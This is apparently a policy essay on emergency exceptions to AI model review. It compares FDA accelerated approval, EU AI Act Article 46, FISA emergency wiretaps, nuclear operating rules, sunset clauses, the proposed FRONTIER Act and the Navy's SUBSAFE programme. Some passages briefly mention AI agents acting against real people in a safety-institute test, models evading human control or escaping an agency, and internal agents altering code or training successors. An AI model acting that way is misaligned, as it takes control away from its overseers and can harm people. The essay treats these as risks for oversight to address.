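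In December 2022 Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act, which lets the FDA require a confirmatory trial to be under way before it grants accelerated approval. The agency must set conditions for the trial, such as enrolment targets and a completion date, by the day of approval, and companies must report on progress about every six months. Failing to run the trial with due diligence is now a violation of the law. The Act also replaced the old hearing with a shorter procedure for withdrawing drugs. An FDA spokesperson told the Associated Press that this lets the agency withdraw them "more quickly" (HealthDay, 2024).

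The FDA used the first of these powers in March 2024, when it declined to approve odronextamab, a lymphoma drug from Regeneron. The company said the only obstacle was slow enrolment in its confirmatory trials. It's too early to judge the reform as a whole. Liu and his co-authors found that the time to withdrawal had already fallen from 9.9 to 3.6 years, but part of that drop reflects when their study ended, because a drug approved in 2017 had not yet been on the market for 9.9 years.

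### The priority vouchers

In June 2025 the FDA announced a much faster review process. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, would give selected products a National Priority Voucher, and the agency would aim to decide on each within one to two months. The FDA's *Commissioner's National Priority Voucher (CNPV) Pilot Program* lists five grounds for a voucher. Three concern medical need, such as a public health crisis, and the other two are affordability and moving production to the United States.

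The standard of proof is formally unchanged. Review teams make their own recommendations and discuss them with a council of senior officials, and the FDA's ordinary drug or biologics centre makes the final decision. But companies could earn a voucher through concessions unrelated to whether the drug worked. The FDA said in November 2025 that some recipients had "agreed to increase affordability" or to move manufacturing to the United States. The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, relays warnings that the vouchers could become a "lucrative gift" to favoured companies and that their legal basis is doubtful. BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty* reported a complaint by Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, that the agency had not answered several congressional inquiries about the programme.

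By November 2026 the FDA had awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the products, some of them at least eight months sooner than usual. *FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) relays a Reuters report that the agency has quietly stopped the programme, but the health department says the pilot continues. No company has received a new voucher since Makary left in May, the council did not vet the two most recent approvals, and career scientists again oversee the timing of the nine applications that remain.

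It is too early to call the 12 approvals safe or unsafe. The first came in December 2025, and if new risks take about four years to emerge, as in Downing's sample, a fair comparison won't be possible before about 2030. Staffing is a concern. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*, describes an agency still recovering from the mass departures of 2025. Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one-to-two-month target almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers", according to RAPS's *DIA*. Carpenter's results suggest he may be right to worry, since a tight target with too few staff is likely to produce unfinished reviews.

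### Work left for after release

The checks that survived best were those the FDA had to complete before authorising or approving a product. Vaccine makers had to show efficacy in large randomised trials with a median follow-up of two months, although the trials were still running. Even with the vouchers, reviewers could refuse approval. The FDA authorised hydroxychloroquine and plasma without such trial evidence because the emergency law allowed it. Confirmatory trials remained a legal duty, but companies often delayed them, and the FDA tolerated this for years. Edward Cliff, one of Liu's co-authors, observes in AACR's *Fewer Than Half of Accelerated Approval Drugs Showed Clinical Benefit* (2024) that the agency gives up "significant leverage" when it converts an accelerated approval to a regular one. Much of that leverage is already lost when sales begin, because patients and doctors come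 to rely on the drug.

Checks after release can work when the seller does not run them. In April 2021, US health agencies paused the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine after doctors reported six cases of a rare blood clot among more than 6.8 million doses. The trial before authorisation was far too small to reveal a risk that rare. The government's reporting system detected it within about two months of authorisation, and the agencies did not have to rely on a study the manufacturer had promised to finish.

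Releasing an AI model provisionally in an emergency, with the full review to follow, would resemble accelerated approval, but the temptation to neglect the review would be greater. Developers replace their models within months, so a company could stall until it had retired the model. A partial remedy, borrowed from the 2022 reform, is to require that the full review already be under way on the day of release. Evaluators outside the developer's control should run the review, and the model should stay on the developer's machines until they finish.

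## Acting first and being reviewed afterwards

Accelerated approval still requires some evidence before a drug goes on sale. A break-glass exception drops that requirement for emergencies in which even a three-day check would come too late. The name comes from fire alarms kept behind glass, which anyone can reach but only by breaking the glass, so that others notice.

A workable exception that allows release before review needs six parts. Suppose ransomware is spreading through a country's hospitals, and an unreviewed AI model might find the flaw the ransomware exploits. The law needs a narrow trigger that a judge could check afterwards, such as "an attack is disabling hospital systems now". It should say who may act, perhaps the head of the national cyber-response team, so that one identifiable person has to justify the decision. Software should record the decision and everything the model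 then does, because people in a crisis forget to take notes and may later want to avoid leaving a record. The official must notify a reviewer within hours, while stopping the model would still help. The reviewer must work for neither the response team nor the developer. A finding that the act was unjustified must have consequences for the release and for the person who ordered it.

### Article 46 of the EU AI Act

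The EU AI Act's *Article 46* creates two ways to use a high-risk system before its conformity assessment is complete. Under the first, a national market surveillance authority (the regulator that polices products on the market) may authorise a specific system within its own country after receiving a justified request. The request must rest on exceptional reasons of public security or the protection of life and health, the environment, or key industrial and infrastructure assets. The authorisation lasts for a limited period while the assessment continues, and the assessment must finish "without undue delay".

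This first route is closer to expedited review than to acting first and being reviewed afterwards. The authority may grant the request only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, such as those on data quality, human oversight and security. For many systems, that is arguably stricter than the normal procedure, in which the maker assesses its own product and no official looks at it before sale. It is unclear how a regulator could reach this conclusion in a day without the finished assessment. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 46 Derogation from Conformity Assessment Procedure* reproduces the recital explaining the exception, which says only that "rapid availability of innovative technologies may be crucial" for health, safety and the environment.

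The second route is a break-glass exception. Police and civil protection authorities may put a specific high-risk system into service without prior authorisation when exceptional reasons of public security make it urgent, or when someone's life or physical safety is under "specific, substantial and imminent threat". They must request authorisation during or after the use, without undue delay. If the regulator refuses, they must immediately stop using the system and discard all the results and outputs.

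The duty to discard works well for output that nobody has acted on yet, such as a list of suspects, but hardly at all for a decision that someone has carried out. For example, a civil protection agency might use unassessed software to rank emergency calls during a flood. If the regulator refuses authorisation two days later, the agency can switch the software off and delete the rankings, but it has already sent out rescue boats based on them.

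Several of the six parts are also weak or missing. The trigger is fairly narrow and the reviewer is outside the police, but the article sets no deadline in hours or days. It doesn't specify which officer may decide, require the emergency use to be logged, or set a penalty for an official who had no good reason to act.

The European Commission and the other member states provide a second check. The national regulator must inform them of each authorisation, though it may leave out sensitive details of police operations. If none of them objects within 15 calendar days, an ordinary temporary authorisation counts as justified. If a member state objects, or the Commission considers the authorisation unlawful, the Commission consults those involved and decides whether it is justified. If it is not, the regulator must withdraw it. This is a useful safeguard against a regulator that is too close to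 its own government, but it depends on someone objecting in time, and the Commission has no fixed deadline for its decision.

### What Article 46 covers, and from when

High-risk systems include software for hiring, credit scoring, policing and border control. Medical devices and some other products follow the emergency exceptions in the laws that govern them. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes.

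Article 46 can apply to a high-risk product built on a general-purpose model, but not to the release of the model itself. General-purpose models have a separate chapter of the Act and need no official approval that an emergency exception could suspend.

Amendments adopted in July 2026 and published on EUR-Lex complicate this further by making the Commission's AI Office the sole supervisor of many systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The Office receives the powers of a market surveillance authority "provided for in this Section", meaning the section on enforcement, but Article 46 is in another part of the Act. A company that needed an urgent authorisation might therefore first have to find out which authority could grant it.

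The amendments also postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, from which Article 46 grants relief. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments did not change Article 46, which, under the timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, has applied since the original date, 16 months before the first of these requirements takes effect.

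Even after December 2027, many systems will not need the Article 46 exception. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A police force could keep using an older system until August 2030 without invoking any emergency. Article 46 has no track record, so evidence on how such exceptions work has to come from elsewhere.

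### Wiretaps before a court order

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) has had an emergency exception since 1978. The government normally needs an order from a special court before it taps a phone for intelligence purposes, but in an emergency the attorney general can authorise the tap first. To do so, the attorney general must find that the facts would justify an order, tell a judge at the time, and then apply for the order.

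When Congress added physical searches to the Act in 1994, it allowed 24 hours for the application, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Amendments to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, 1994-2006*. Congress extended the deadline to 72 hours after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and to seven days in 2008. If the court refuses, the surveillance must stop, and the government generally can't use in court what it collected or disclose information about Americans. The attorney general can make an exception if the information indicates a threat of death or serious injury.

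Use of the emergency power rose steeply after the 2001 attacks. Attorney General John Ashcroft testified in March 2003 that he had authorised more than 170 emergency searches since the attacks, compared with 47 by his predecessors over 20 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Expands Clandestine Surveillance Operations*. Fox News' *Attorney General Gives FISA Court a Workout* gives the earlier period as 23 years and counts wiretaps as well as searches. Both outlets noted that the total had tripled, but because the recent period was much shorter, the yearly rate had risen about fiftyfold. Fox also reported more than 1,000 FISA applications in 2002, so emergencies were perhaps a tenth of the total. That is a high share for an exception, though the country had just suffered a major attack.

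According to a report to Congress that the U.S. Department of Justice (2016) later declassified in part, the government met its filing deadlines for emergency surveillance in the first half of 2005. Officials filed the papers for every emergency search or wiretap within 72 hours, and met a 48-hour limit for devices that record only which numbers a phone contacts. The court approved every application or accepted the other papers the government filed. This perfect record could mean that the attorney general chose his cases carefully, or that judges were reluctant to stop surveillance already under way.

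Outsiders cannot easily tell which, because officials blacked out the number of emergencies. The U.S. Code requires the attorney general to tell congressional committees twice a year how many emergency physical searches he authorised and how many the court later approved or denied. The public *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists 352 orders of the main kind in 2023, 342 in 2024 and 278 in 2025, but not how many began as emergencies. It also describes a refusal in January 2025, when the court found that the FBI had not shown probable cause for using a classified technique. The court is evidently able to refuse requests, but a single refusal is little evidence for judging its review.

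The FBI also had a shortcut with no later court review. From 2003, its agents sent telephone companies "exigent letters" that asked for records at once and usually said that a subpoena would follow. In 2007 the Justice Department's inspector general counted more than 700 of these letters, covering about 3,000 phone numbers. Agents had sent some when there was no emergency, and had claimed to have already requested subpoenas when they hadn't. The comparison with wiretaps is imperfect because phone records are less intrusive. Still, the FBI neglected a promise that no outsider was checking, even though it met the 72-hour deadline for going to a judge.

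President George W. Bush bypassed FISA despite its emergency exception. In October 2001 he secretly authorised the National Security Agency to intercept some international calls and emails of people in the United States without court orders, and the programme stayed outside FISA until 2007. After the press revealed it, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales argued that emergency authorisation was too slow because he had to be sure beforehand that each application would satisfy the law. Critics replied that Congress could have changed the rule if the president had asked. Officials would have the same argument for bypassing an AI exception if they had to assemble a full case before acting. It is safer to require one or two facts at the start and the full justification within a few days.

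### When a reactor operator may break the rules

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered what an operator should do if following the plant's licence would make an accident worse. In 1983 it adopted a rule for this, 10 CFR 50.54(x). Operators may depart from a licence condition in an emergency when the action is "immediately needed to protect the public health and safety" and they can see no immediate alternative within the licence that would protect people equally well.

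A licensed senior operator must approve the action before anyone takes it. The plant must notify the Commission as soon as practical and within an hour, then send a written report within 60 days. The Commission stations inspectors at every operating plant and can take enforcement action if the departure was unjustified. It publishes event reports, so outsiders can look up individual cases. Of the exceptions described here, this one comes closest to having all six parts.

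Operators appear to use the rule rarely, probably because it permits only actions that protect people, so a company can't invoke it simply to keep selling electricity. An operator that wants to keep a plant running during a heatwave in breach of a licence condition must first ask the Commission for "enforcement discretion". Staff can decide by telephone within hours. Under a separate rule for national security emergencies, the instruction must come through the Commission, so a plant manager cannot declare such an emergency.

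An AI developer's closest equivalent to 50.54(x) would be permission to restrict a model, patch it or switch it off without waiting for approval. Releasing an unreviewed model to meet a sudden demand is more like running the plant through the heatwave, for which the nuclear regulator requires a quick decision beforehand. A government that allowed break-glass releases of AI models would therefore be giving developers more freedom than reactor operators have.

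### Hospitals where the exception became routine

Hospital record systems show what happens when overriding access controls is too easy. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs* (2006), Lillian Røstad and Ole Edsberg examined a month of access logs from a Norwegian system. Staff without normal access to a patient's record could still open it by giving a reason, and the software logged what they did.

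Users invoked the exception about 295,000 times in the month. About 43 per cent of the roughly 12,000 users did so, opening the records of 54 per cent of about 99,000 patients. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that the use was too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional. Many users had picked a standard reason from a list or typed something uninformative, and the log was too large to audit for misuse. A reviewer spending two minutes on each entry would have needed nearly 10,000 hours, or a month's work for about 60 people. By comparison, Ashcroft's emergency authorisations averaged about ten a month.

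Most of the staff were probably doing their jobs. The normal rules had not anticipated who would need which records, so people used the exception instead. Røstad and Edsberg suggested using the more informative reasons to improve the ordinary rules, which would reduce the need for exceptions. An emergency route for AI could be overused in the same way if it took a minute and the normal review took months. Developers and ministries would have a strong incentive to describe ordinary deadlines as emergencies, and reviewers would have no time to look closely at the serious cases. A law could require the regulator to revise the ordinary procedure once the exception has been used, say, five times in a year.

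### How much a later review can undo

Whether it makes sense to act first depends on how much harm the reviewer can still prevent afterwards. The earlier inequality for waiving a review can be adapted to show this. Acting first and reviewing later is better than waiting when

D × c > p × d × H × (1 − r)

The left side is still the harm from waiting, and p × d × H is the harm that a review before release prevents on average. The new term, r, is the share of that harm that reviewers can still prevent if they find the defect after release. A later review prevents just as much harm as an earlier one if r is 1. If r is 0, the review comes too late to prevent any harm, so the inequality is the same as the one for a waiver.

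In the invented cyberattack example, waiting for a three-day review cost $60 million and avoided $200 million of harm on average. Releasing the model first would therefore be better only if r, the share of that harm the later review could still prevent, were above 70 per cent. Acting first would save the $60 million, at an expected cost of $20 million if r were 90 per cent and $200 million if r were zero.

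A model on the developer's own machines can have a high r, because the developer can cut off access, as Anthropic did worldwide in June 2026. But r is never quite 1. A user who has already found a software flaw with the model still knows about it after losing access, and someone may have used the model's answers to train another model. Withdrawal also becomes harder once hospitals depend on the model, much as regulators found it hard to remove drugs that patients were already taking. These problems are all smaller if the developer gives logged access to 20 vetted defenders rather than opening the model to the public.

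For published weights, r is close to zero because nobody can recall the copies. A draft of the 2026 amendments in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) recognises this difference when discussing AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. It says that what a provider must do to correct misuse should depend on what is reasonable given how it released the system, and mentions open-source releases. That is fair to a provider that has lost control of its system, but the provider's limited ability to correct misuse after release is a reason for a release gate to require more before publication.

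Giving the weights to a ministry is easier to reverse than publishing them, but the reviewer has to trust the ministry to delete its copy. In a war, the ministry may refuse, or may have copied the weights to several secure networks. Running the model on machines that the developer or the reviewer can switch off would avoid most of this problem.

For a model used only inside the company that built it, r depends on what the model has been allowed to do, even if its weights never leave the company and it looks easy to withdraw. If it only gives advice, staff can discard any advice they haven't followed. If it works as an agent, it may already have changed code, sent messages or helped to train its successor, and switching it off reverses none of that. The agents that acted against real people during a test at Britain's AI Security Institute had not been released to customers. Reviewers could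 undo much more if the model worked on an isolated copy of the company's systems, with backups and no internet access.

| Emergency release | What a later refusal can still achieve | Suitable for break-glass use? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, a few named users, full logs | Ends access within hours, and shows who did what | Yes |
| Hosted model, general public | Ends access, but misuse is hard to trace | No, review it first |
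| Internal use for advice only | Ends use, and staff can discard unused advice | Yes |
| Internal agent on isolated copies | Ends use and restores the backups | Yes, if nothing leaves the copy before review |
| Internal agent on live systems | Ends use, but completed actions may stand | No |
| Weights on a ministry's own machines | Depends on the ministry's cooperation | No, unless an outsider can switch them off |
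| Published weights | Almost nothing | No |

The answers in the table assume that the reviewer is ready to start at once. Each day of use gives a hidden defect more time to do damage, so r falls while the review is delayed. An emergency law for AI could allow the named official to open access for, say, 72 hours, with notice to the reviewer within one hour. Access would then end unless the reviewer had approved it. The developer should also be free to cut off access on its own during those 72 hours if it sees something dangerous in the logs.

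## Exceptions that expire

A 72-hour limit on break-glass access is a very short sunset clause. Most sunset clauses run for months or years. Their main effect is that supporters of an exception must find the votes to keep it, rather than opponents having to find the votes to end it. If the supporters fail, the ordinary rule returns.

In 1789, Thomas Jefferson suggested to James Madison that every law should lapse after 19 years, so that no generation could bind the next. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues for expiring laws on more practical grounds, since legislators know little when a crisis begins and can decide again once they know more. But Rebecca Kysar's *The Sun Also Rises* (2006), a study of expiring tax breaks, argues that lawmakers can extract campaign contributions each time a break comes up for renewal. An end date also makes an exception easier to pass, because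 doubters can tell themselves it is only temporary.

### What gives an end date its force

Who decides on renewal matters as much as the length of each term, though drafters tend to argue about length. If an exception runs for L days at a time and each renewal has a probability q of failing, the exception lasts L/q days on average. With invented numbers, a 90-day exception whose renewals fail 5 per cent of the time lasts about five years, while a one-year exception whose renewals fail half the time lasts two. If renewal practically never fails, as with American national emergencies, a shorter term only adds paperwork.

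In the formula, q is constant, but it often falls as agencies come to depend on a power. Requiring a larger majority for each renewal, as Ackerman proposes, is one way to raise it again.

Requiring a new finding helps, because otherwise an official can copy last year's notice and change the date. The law also has to deal with reissue, because an end date doesn't limit an order if the official can let it lapse on Monday and sign an identical one on Tuesday.

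Finally, the law must specify what happens, once an exception expires, to anything released while it was in force. The release can end, continue, or continue only if it has passed the full review by then. If every release may continue, developers have a reason to rush out whatever they can on the last day.

### The clock in the FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the *FRONTIER Act*, a bipartisan U.S. House bill from July 2026, addresses most of these choices in detail. It would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The secretary would have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model helping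 with weapons, committing serious crimes without human oversight, or evading human control.

An order under the bill could stop a release before it happened, but the bill does not create a release gate because no developer would need approval before release.

The secretary can start with a provisional order, which needs only a preliminary determination. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary explains in writing why the danger is too urgent for that. A final order requires a written finding with facts and reasons. The table shows how one order proceeds when the developer waits until the last day to ask for a hearing.

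| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretary serves a provisional order, which takes effect at once |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress the order and its preliminary basis |
| 10 | Last day for the developer to apply for a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the secretary to hold the hearing and decide |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| 134 | A final order issued on day 44 lapses, unless the secretary renews it |
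| 224 | The first renewal lapses, unless the secretary renews again |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by applying early. If it applies on day 1, the secretary must decide by day 31, and the order lapses seven days after the decision.

The timeout rule favours the developer, because a secretary who misses the deadline can lose the order altogether. A final order is possible only while a provisional one is in force, and only after a decision on any hearing the developer has requested. If there is still no decision on day 45, the restriction ends. The secretary can't then reimpose substantially the same restriction through another provisional order unless the facts are "materially different".

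Renewal is the weak point, because the secretary can renew a final order for up to 90 days at a time, as often as he likes, without anyone's consent. He must make a new finding each time, based on the facts at that date, but he will already have decided several times that the danger is real. Three renewals would keep a model restricted for more than a year. Section 8 also sets an end date for each order but not for the power itself.

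Outside review is limited until the secretary issues a final order. The secretary bears the burden of proof at the hearing, but the secretary's own department runs it. A developer can challenge a final order or a renewal in the federal district court in Washington. Before a final order, judges may hear only constitutional claims. The secretary must publish final orders and renewals, with redactions, but need not publish provisional orders, so the public might not know for up to 45 days why a model became unavailable.

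### Exclusivity and the government's own uses

Any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only under Section 8. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists this among the section's main features. A developer could sue to stop any other restriction imposed on that ground.

The clause is relevant to cases like the June 2026 order against Anthropic, which had no end date. In comments on an earlier version of the bill, the legal research institute LawAI said that improvised government action against a model, without due process for the company, was a serious problem for legislation to fix. Under section 8, the 45-day clock would have applied to the June order if catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the reason for it. An official could try to avoid the clock by citing trade policy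 or foreign access instead, and a judge would then have to determine the real reason.

Exclusivity restrains officials who want to limit a model, but places no comparable restraint on those who want one released. The definition of catastrophic risk also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". If the military lawfully used a model for cyberattacks, the danger from that use could not justify an order, however great. The secretary could probably still act on a separate danger from the same model, such as the help it gave to criminals. It is less clear whether the exclusion would cover a model that evaded a federal agency's control, because the agency's use might be lawful but the escape itself would not be anyone's lawful activity.

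### The same clock for an order that relaxes review

Now suppose a law had a release gate, and used section 8's clock for orders that let a developer skip it.

| Rule in section 8 | When the order restricts a model | If the order let out an unreviewed model |
|---|---|---|
| A provisional order lasts up to 45 days | The developer loses sales and customers lose access | Defects have 45 days in which to do damage |
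| The developer may request a hearing | The company that the order harms can contest it | The company benefits from the order, so nobody contests it |
| Courts wait for a final order | The developer goes weeks without a judge | A judge may arrive after the harm |
| The order lapses | The developer may release the model again | Access ends only if the law says so, and published weights stay public |
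| A repeat needs different facts | No endless suspension by reissue | No endless exception by reissue |

The lack of a hearing is the most serious problem. With nobody to request one, the ten days would run out, and the secretary could issue a final order on day 11. An unreviewed model could stay in use for as many as 134 days before the secretary had to make a second finding.

A drafter could keep the rules on new findings and repeat orders. Someone other than the developer, such as the reviewer or a representative of those at risk, would need the right to demand a hearing, and a court would need the power to act from the first day. The first period should also be much shorter. The American testing centre took 22 days to do its broad assessment of GLM-5.2, so a 45-day exception would last longer than even a full review.

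Section 8 offers a good way to prevent one kind of evasion. Unless an order says otherwise, the order also covers later versions made by modifying the model's weights and new models trained largely on the model's outputs. When a relaxing order expires, it should expire for those models too. Otherwise a developer could fine-tune the model in the week before expiry, rename it and keep it on the market.

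### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In September, Trahan and Don Beyer urged House leaders to act on AI (Rep. Lori Trahan's office, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

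The sponsors are now rewriting the bill. On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version that would let states keep their own stronger AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The full text had not appeared by 29 November, so the deadlines described here are from the July version. The bill will die if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027, though the sponsors could reintroduce it.

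### The PATRIOT Act

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001, by 357 votes to 66 in the House and 98 to 1 in the Senate. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were set to expire on 31 December 2005. After two short extensions, Congress made 14 of them permanent in March 2006.

The two powers that stayed temporary allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone, and court orders for business records under section 215. A third temporary power, added in 2004, covered foreign "lone wolf" suspects with no known link to a terrorist group. In May 2011 Congress extended all three for four years, by 72 to 23 in the Senate and 250 to 153 in the House. The public did not know then that the government was using section 215 to collect Americans' phone records in bulk, which Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, revealed two years later.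 A renewal vote is a poor check on a power when legislators can't openly debate how it is being used.

The next deadline fell on 1 June 2015, after Snowden's leak and less than a month after an appeals court had ruled that the law did not authorise bulk collection. Senate leaders wanted to extend the powers unchanged but couldn't get the votes, and the powers lapsed for almost two days. The Senate then passed the USA FREEDOM Act by 67 to 32. It restored the powers until December 2019 but ended bulk collection of phone records. The leak and the ruling gave Congress reasons for reform, but without the deadline the Senate's leaders would have had little reason to hold a vote. This is probably the best example of a sunset clause working as its defenders hope.

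After a short extension, the three powers expired on 15 March 2020. The House had passed a renewal by 278 to 136 four days earlier. The Senate passed an amended version by 80 to 16 in May, but President Trump threatened a veto and House leaders cancelled their vote. Large majorities in both houses had voted for renewal, but never for the same text. If the powers had been permanent, they would have stayed in force despite this disagreement.

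The lapse was only partial, because a savings clause let officials keep using the powers in investigations that had begun before the deadline. It also had less effect on the agencies because the NSA had already shut down its successor phone-records programme and the government had never used the lone-wolf power.

### Section 702

Section 702 of FISA, passed in 2008, lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each target. The FISA court approves the general rules once a year. The agencies use Section 702 heavily, and for a long time Congress always renewed it.

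| Renewal | House | Senate | New end date |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2012 | 301–118 | 73–23 | December 2017 |
| January 2018 | 256–164 | 65–34 | December 2023 |
| April 2024 | 273–147 | 60–34 | April 2026 |

These votes gave Congress a real chance to change the programme, which also picks up Americans' messages. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant before officials searched for those messages failed in the House on a tie, 212 to 212. That year's renewal restricted the FBI's searches but widened the range of companies that the government could compel to help, which shows that supporters of an emergency power can also use a deadline to enlarge it.

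In 2026 Congress lacked the votes to extend the FISA surveillance program again, after moving its April deadline to 12 June. A week before the new deadline, a procedural vote on another extension failed in the Senate when seven Republicans joined the Democrats (CBS News, *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears*, 2026). On 11 June the House failed to pass a short extension and then left for a recess (Roll Call, *House vote puts surveillance authority on path to lapse*, 2026). The next day, *Surveillance authority nears historic lapse as House deadlock meets intelligence leadership fight* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the authority as about to expire for the first time, during a separate dispute over who should run the intelligence agencies.

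Even if Section 702 lapsed completely, collection would not stop at once. Under a transition rule, the court's yearly approvals stay valid until they expire, although companies might be more willing to resist. CBS News' *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring* (2026) noted a debate over what a lapse means. The rule spares the agencies a sudden loss of intelligence, but it also gives everyone less reason to meet the deadline. A similar rule in an AI law would let an unreviewed model stay in use for months after its exception ends.

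### The Coronavirus Act

The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020, without a formal vote. Most of its temporary powers were due to end after two years. Ministers could end them sooner or extend them by up to six months. Every six months, the House of Commons also had to decide on a motion that the temporary provisions "should not yet expire".

MPs approved the motion by 330 to 24 in September 2020, by 484 to 76 in March 2021, and without a formal vote in October 2021. They could only keep or end the whole package, which included help for the health service and sick pay as well as coercive powers. In the first two votes, they kept a coercive power over people who might be infectious, even though the Crown Prosecution Service had found in May 2020 that all 44 charges it reviewed under the Act were wrong.

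The two-year limit had more effect, ending most of the remaining temporary powers in March 2022. Ministers extended a few, including some for remote court hearings, and Parliament made video hearings permanent through other laws. By then the government wanted to show that the pandemic measures were over, so the deadline was easy to respect. The government had also never needed the Act for most of the lockdown in England, because ministers had ordered people to stay at home under the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984, which remains in force.

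### Which exceptions ended

These three laws give some support to both sceptics and defenders of sunset clauses. Congress made 14 PATRIOT Act provisions permanent and renewed Section 702 three times, and the votes in the Commons were lopsided. But a deadline led to a real reform in 2015, and powers ended in 2020 and 2022. Three laws are a small sample, and legislators tend to attach end dates to powers that are already controversial, so some of these powers might have ended anyway.

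Still, the exceptions that ended either needed someone else's consent to continue or had a legal cap on how long whoever was using them could extend them alone. American national emergencies have neither limit, and dozens are still running. Requiring outside consent didn't guarantee that an exception would end, since Congress agreed to extend Section 702 three times.

The exceptions also differed in how much institutions still depended on them. Congress let the PATRIOT Act powers lapse when the agencies had little remaining use for some of them, and British ministers no longer wanted most of theirs. Remote hearings, which the courts had built into their work, stayed. Section 702 is a partial counterexample because the agencies still relied on it in June 2026, although the transition rule lessened the effect of losing it.

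A ministry can come to depend on an AI model within weeks by building it into daily work. An exception for an unreviewed model should therefore expire before that happens, and the official who granted it should not be able to renew it alone. If each exception covers only one model and one use, nobody has to vote for a dangerous exception to save a useful one. The law should also cap the total length of an exception, including renewals, at, say, 30 days, which is long enough to finish the full review. A model that had not passed by then would have to be switched off.

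## Reviewers who can refuse

When an exception expires and the model still hasn't passed its review, someone has to refuse it and enforce the refusal. Many officials have a formal veto that wouldn't work in a crisis, usually because they lack one of five things.

A reviewer must be able to stop a release, not merely withhold an endorsement. She must know what the developer is releasing, including the exact version of the model, its test results and the safeguards around it. The people who want the model released must not be able to dismiss her. Her funding should come from outside the programme she reviews, because a manager who can't fire her may still be able to leave her without staff. Someone else should be responsible for the schedule, since a reviewer who is blamed for delays will tend to approve releases too easily.

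### The loss of USS Thresher

The US Navy created a veto with several of these features after the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank on 10 April 1963 during a deep test dive off the north-eastern United States, killing all 129 people aboard. Nobody knows the exact cause, but Sullivan (2003) gave Congress the Navy's best reconstruction in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*.

The boat had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last shipyard stay, inspectors tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them on a "not-to-delay vessel" basis, meaning the testing could not hold up her return to sea. Fourteen per cent of the tested joints were substandard. If the rest were no better, she sailed with more than 400 bad joints. At least one probably failed at depth. Water flooded the engine room, spray short-circuited electrical equipment, and the reactor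 shut down. The crew tried to surface by blowing out the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air pipes probably froze and blocked them.

The inspectors had found the defect in time, but apparently they had no power to keep the boat in port while someone checked the other joints.

### How SUBSAFE certification works

The Navy set up its Submarine Safety Program, SUBSAFE, less than two months later and issued the certification rules that December. SUBSAFE is deliberately limited to keeping water out of the submarine and getting it back to the surface if it floods. Other offices deal with fires, weapons and the reactor.

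As Sullivan described it, a new submarine goes through a chain of checks:

1. The building contract sets the safety requirements for design, materials, construction and testing.
2. Workers record and sign for what they do, on weld forms and test sheets for example. Without this "objective quality evidence" the Navy will not certify the boat, however good the work was.
3. The contractor, and the government supervisor assigned to it, state formally that the work complies.
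4. Auditors check a sample of the records and of the installed equipment.
5. The programme manager assembles the evidence against a checklist and presents it to a senior certifying official, who decides whether the boat may begin sea trials.
6. After the trials, officials review the boat again before allowing unrestricted operations.

Certification also continues through the boat's life. Anyone who opens a certified system must document the work and restore the system to its certified state. An AI gate needs a similar rule for training after approval.

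The Navy divides authority over this process among three offices. Programme managers are responsible for cost, schedule and performance. Engineers in a separate technical authority set the requirements, and only they can approve exceptions. A safety and quality office audits the work. The programme manager presents the evidence with the other two offices present, and any of the three can halt certification until someone resolves the problem. So the manager who would be blamed for a late submarine can't waive a requirement to save time.

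NASA had not separated these jobs when it lost the space shuttle Columbia in February 2003. The accident investigation board recommended a technical authority that would control all waivers, get its funding directly from NASA headquarters, and have "no connection to or responsibility for schedule or program cost".

SUBSAFE's reviewers are only partly protected, because all three offices belong to the same naval command and the Navy can reassign their officers or cut their staff. Sullivan told Congress that after years of mandated downsizing he was worried about having enough engineers to oversee submarine work properly.

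### A good record with one bad decade

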